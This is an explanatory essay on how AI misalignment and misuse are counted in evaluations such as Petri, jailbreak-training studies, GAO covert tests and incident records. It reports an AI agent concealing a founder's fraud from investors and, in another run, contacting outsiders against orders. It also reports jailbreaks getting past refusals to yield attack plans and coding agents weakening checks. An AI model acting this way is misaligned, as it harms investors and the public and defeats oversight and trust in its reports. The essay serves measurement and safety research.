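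When Anthropic announced its Petri tool in October 2025, it listed "cooperation with human misuse" among the "misaligned behaviors" that the tool had drawn out of 14 leading models, along with deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic also published an overall score for "misaligned behavior", which ranged from about 0.15 for the best models to about 0.44 for the worst. Because this score combines these behaviors, it doesn't show whether a model lied to its user or helped someone misuse it.

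The individual dimensions are more informative because they let readers distinguish what a model did by itself from what someone got it to do. *Scorer*, a page of Petri's documentation, lists 36 dimensions. Fifteen have names that begin with "unprompted", such as unprompted blackmail and unprompted deception of the user, and most of these cover things a model does on its own initiative. Cooperation with misuse is a separate dimension, for a model that goes along with people who have "clearly harmful aims".

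The dimensions overlap a good deal. If a model wrote a bomb recipe for a terrorist, the judge could mark it down for cooperating with misuse, facilitating terrorism, and doing something concerning, so adding up the scores would count one answer three times. Another dimension covers clearly bad actions with "no hesitation or pretext". A model that answered because of the chemistry teacher's story would presumably score better on that dimension than one that answered the blunt request, so the judge can take some account of gullibility.

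Petri's averages also depend on which scenarios the researchers include. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on each target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per target for each dimension. Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave in a particular way, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model always helps criminals, and 10 of 100 scenarios feature one. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average for cooperating with misuse will be about 0.1. If the researchers replace ten of the other scenarios with ones that feature criminals, the same model's average will double.

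For this reason, Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises comparing scores between models or runs under the same scoring rules, and not reading much into the absolute numbers. It also advises checking first whether the auditor set up a sensible scenario and whether the target noticed it was being tested.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) lists jailbreaks among ten alignment failures. The study investigated whether AI agents could invent training methods that fix common faults in small models. The other nine failures are prompt injection, deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty.

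The conditions for counting a failure depend on its type. A model counts as deceptive only when it states something that it "privately knows to be false". For a jailbreak, the model only has to comply with a harmful request made through an adversarial prompt. A model that answers a harmful request written in code therefore fails equally whether or not it recognises the danger.

Chen and colleagues score each fault by how much of the gap between the original model's test score and a perfect score the new training closes. For example, if a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the training closed half the gap, because it gained 30 of a possible 60 points. The jailbreak tests used for training include a persona, a rewritten request and an added string of text. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement.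 A method that halved the gap for personas and rewritten requests but didn't improve resistance to added strings would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it a third.

This is a good way to find training that works against several kinds of attack. The broad list does no harm here either, because the agents can work on a fault without anyone deciding whether it is misalignment. But a better jailbreak score would not show that a model's goals had improved, since the model might only have learned to recognise more disguises.

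In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of alignment failure. In harmful compliance, the model does something harmful because the user asked. In agentic misalignment, it acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions. In one of their simulations, the founder of a failing start-up has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from his investors. GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, sent the investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, wrote a reassuring reply to an investor who had questioned the figure, and removed the payment from the accounts. It refused only when the founder asked it to falsify the minutes of a board meeting.

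In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and told the lawyer and the investors, although Marcus had ordered it to stop. Lynch and colleagues treat both runs as alignment failures and think the model should have refused. On their view, a model can be misaligned by obeying a bad user or by secretly working against one. This view fits a definition of alignment based on norms, like Millière's, much better than one based on trying to do what the user wants.

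They also want to know whether a model that helped with something harmful missed the harm or recognised it and carried on, because the two cases need different safeguards. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal a fraud. But it had read the relevant files, and in a neighbouring run it identified the problem and refused to send the figure. This shows that the model could recognise the harm, but it is weaker evidence that it did so in the run where it helped Marcus.

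### Ten incidents and four totals

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the developer of an open model investigates ten successful attempts to get instructions for chemical weapons. Four used persona framing, three used persuasive reframing, and two disguised the request as code. In the tenth, the adversary tampered with the weights of a copy by training it to imitate harmful answers. All ten adversaries meant to cause harm.

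Suppose also that the developer can measure what the model recognised, and that the results resemble those of the experiments on small models. The model detects the harm in the persona prompts before it answers, but detects the harm in the persuasive requests only after it starts writing. The requests in code produce only a weak signal even then, and the tampered copy has lost most of its ability to recognise harm. The table shows how many incidents count as misalignment under four possible rules.

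| An incident is misalignment if... | Persona framing | Persuasive reframing | Disguised request | Weight tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bad intent was the model's and not the user's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the model recognised the harm in the prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| the model clearly recognised the harm by the time it was answering | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| the model produced a forbidden output | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

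The developer could truthfully report that none of the incidents involved misalignment, or that all of them did. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by "which actor has bad intent". If each incident can have only one label, this gives a total of zero misalignment incidents. But they allow the categories to overlap, so they needn't accept that total. The jailbreak test used by Chen and colleagues corresponds to the bottom row.

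A total of zero is the least useful for judging the model. It would still be zero if the model's refusals stopped working completely, because the adversaries would be just as guilty. Ten is a good count of how often the safeguards failed, but as a count of misalignment it includes cases where the model didn't recognise what someone was asking for. Four and seven are closer to what people usually mean by misalignment because they exclude those cases.

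Those two totals are also the most easily changed. If the model were more like Qwen, in which rewritten requests still produced a signal of harm, all three persuasive requests would count from the start and the total of four would become seven. If the adversary had tampered with the weights by rewarding harmful answers, the altered copy could probably still recognise harm, and the totals would be five and eight.

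### What an attack success rate leaves out

A count of four or ten incidents would not show how often a model fails, because that also depends on how many times people used it. An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried in a test. Testers choose those attacks because they might work, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, few of which are attacks.

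Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and 20% of attempts succeed. Then about 20 conversations in a million end in a successful jailbreak. A more resistant model with a success rate of 2% would have only two per million if people attacked it equally often. If it were also more capable and attracted ten times as many attempts, the number would rise to 20 again. A developer that wants to predict harm needs to know both how often people attack its model and how often they succeed.

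To study ordinary use, researchers can start from a collection of real conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does this for AI agents that write software, using a language model to score each session for signs that the agent exaggerated how complete its work was or weakened the checks on it. A developer could look for jailbreaks in its own records this way, but it would miss some, because a reviewer who reads the chemistry teacher's conversation has no more proof than the model had that the teacher is lying.

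A low success rate per attempt can be misleading because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than these figures, while one who keeps repeating a hopeless prompt may never succeed. A developer that notices the attempts can also close the account.

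The same test results can also give very different success rates, depending on whether testers count attempts or requests. If they try ten versions of each of 100 harmful requests and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of requests that the model answered at least once could be anywhere from 5%, if all the successes came from the same five requests, to 50%, if each came from a different request. Someone who needs one particular recipe cares about the share of requests, because they get the recipe even if the model refuses nine times before answering.

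Petri's scores partly reflect this persistence. When the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and the judge reads the abandoned attempts as well as the final one. A Petri score therefore describes how a model behaved under pressure from a particular auditor, and a different auditor might have got a different result.

Testers can also directly measure the effort a jailbreak takes. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) found that, in less than 12 hours, each produced a workable plan for either a car bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at some stage by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the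 testers got round this with common techniques, so a transcript with many refusals can still end in a serious failure.

GAO's result is alarming, but it doesn't include the share of prompts that worked, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A time limit is also hard to interpret unless readers know who was attempting the jailbreak. Shah and colleagues point out that real attackers may put in much more effort than a developer's testers, and suggest compensating by giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

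Small tests also add uncertainty. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. With their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 16%. They warn against using their figures to rank models, partly for this reason and partly because they had searched for scenarios that made particular models misbehave. A model's low rate may only reflect which scenarios they found.

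### Recording three things separately

An incident record could have separate entries for what the user intended, whether the model detected the harm, and which safeguard failed, so that an investigator doesn't have to choose one label. For the chemistry teacher case, it might show that the user wanted a weapon, that the model detected dangerous content once it began to answer, and that its trained refusal failed and no classifier was in place.

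Anyone could then work out all four totals in the table from the same ten records, and people with different definitions of misalignment would at least be counting the same facts. The entries would also help developers choose a repair. If the model keeps missing the harm in coded requests, the developer can train it on more codes or add a classifier that decodes them, but more examples of codes won't help if the model recognises the harm and answers anyway.

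Research on AI agents gives another reason to separate the entries. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 45 tasks from two standard tests of prompt injection and thought of an innocent explanation for every one. For example, forwarding a security code to an outsider might be theft or what the user asked for, so the action alone doesn't show whether anything went wrong. Recording only "harmful action" would also obscure the difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection, which they think need different defences. Checking who gave an instruction can stop an injection, but not a jailbreak by an authorised user.

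They add that an agent can pass a security test only because it isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. The agent has still accepted an instruction it should have ignored. An entry for the safeguard would record that failure even if no harm followed, and the developer could fix it before releasing a more capable version.

The main drawback is that somebody has to read the transcripts. Companies usually hold them, and users may not want investigators to see the private conversations they contain. Without the transcripts, an outsider can often establish from a confession or a police investigation that a person meant harm, but can say almost nothing about what the model recognised. The user's intention isn't always clear either.

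Recognition is the hardest entry to fill in. Internal harm signals and written reasoning are both uncertain evidence. Having a fresh copy of the model judge the request shows what the model can recognise, but doesn't establish what it recognised at the time. Even with full access to its models, Anthropic needed weeks to reassess its own test incidents, and few investigators could repeat that work.

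The recognition field would therefore be "unknown" in many records, at least at first. That is better than a guess, as long as nobody later treats "unknown" as "no". Companies would also fill in many entries about their own products, so each entry should list the evidence for it.

Keeping a full record of every attempt would be far too much work in a test with thousands of them. Testers could record only whether the safeguards failed, then study recognition in a small random sample. A full record makes more sense for incidents in which people were harmed, because companies may have to report many of these to a regulator anyway, and a wrong diagnosis could leave the same fault in place for the next attacker.
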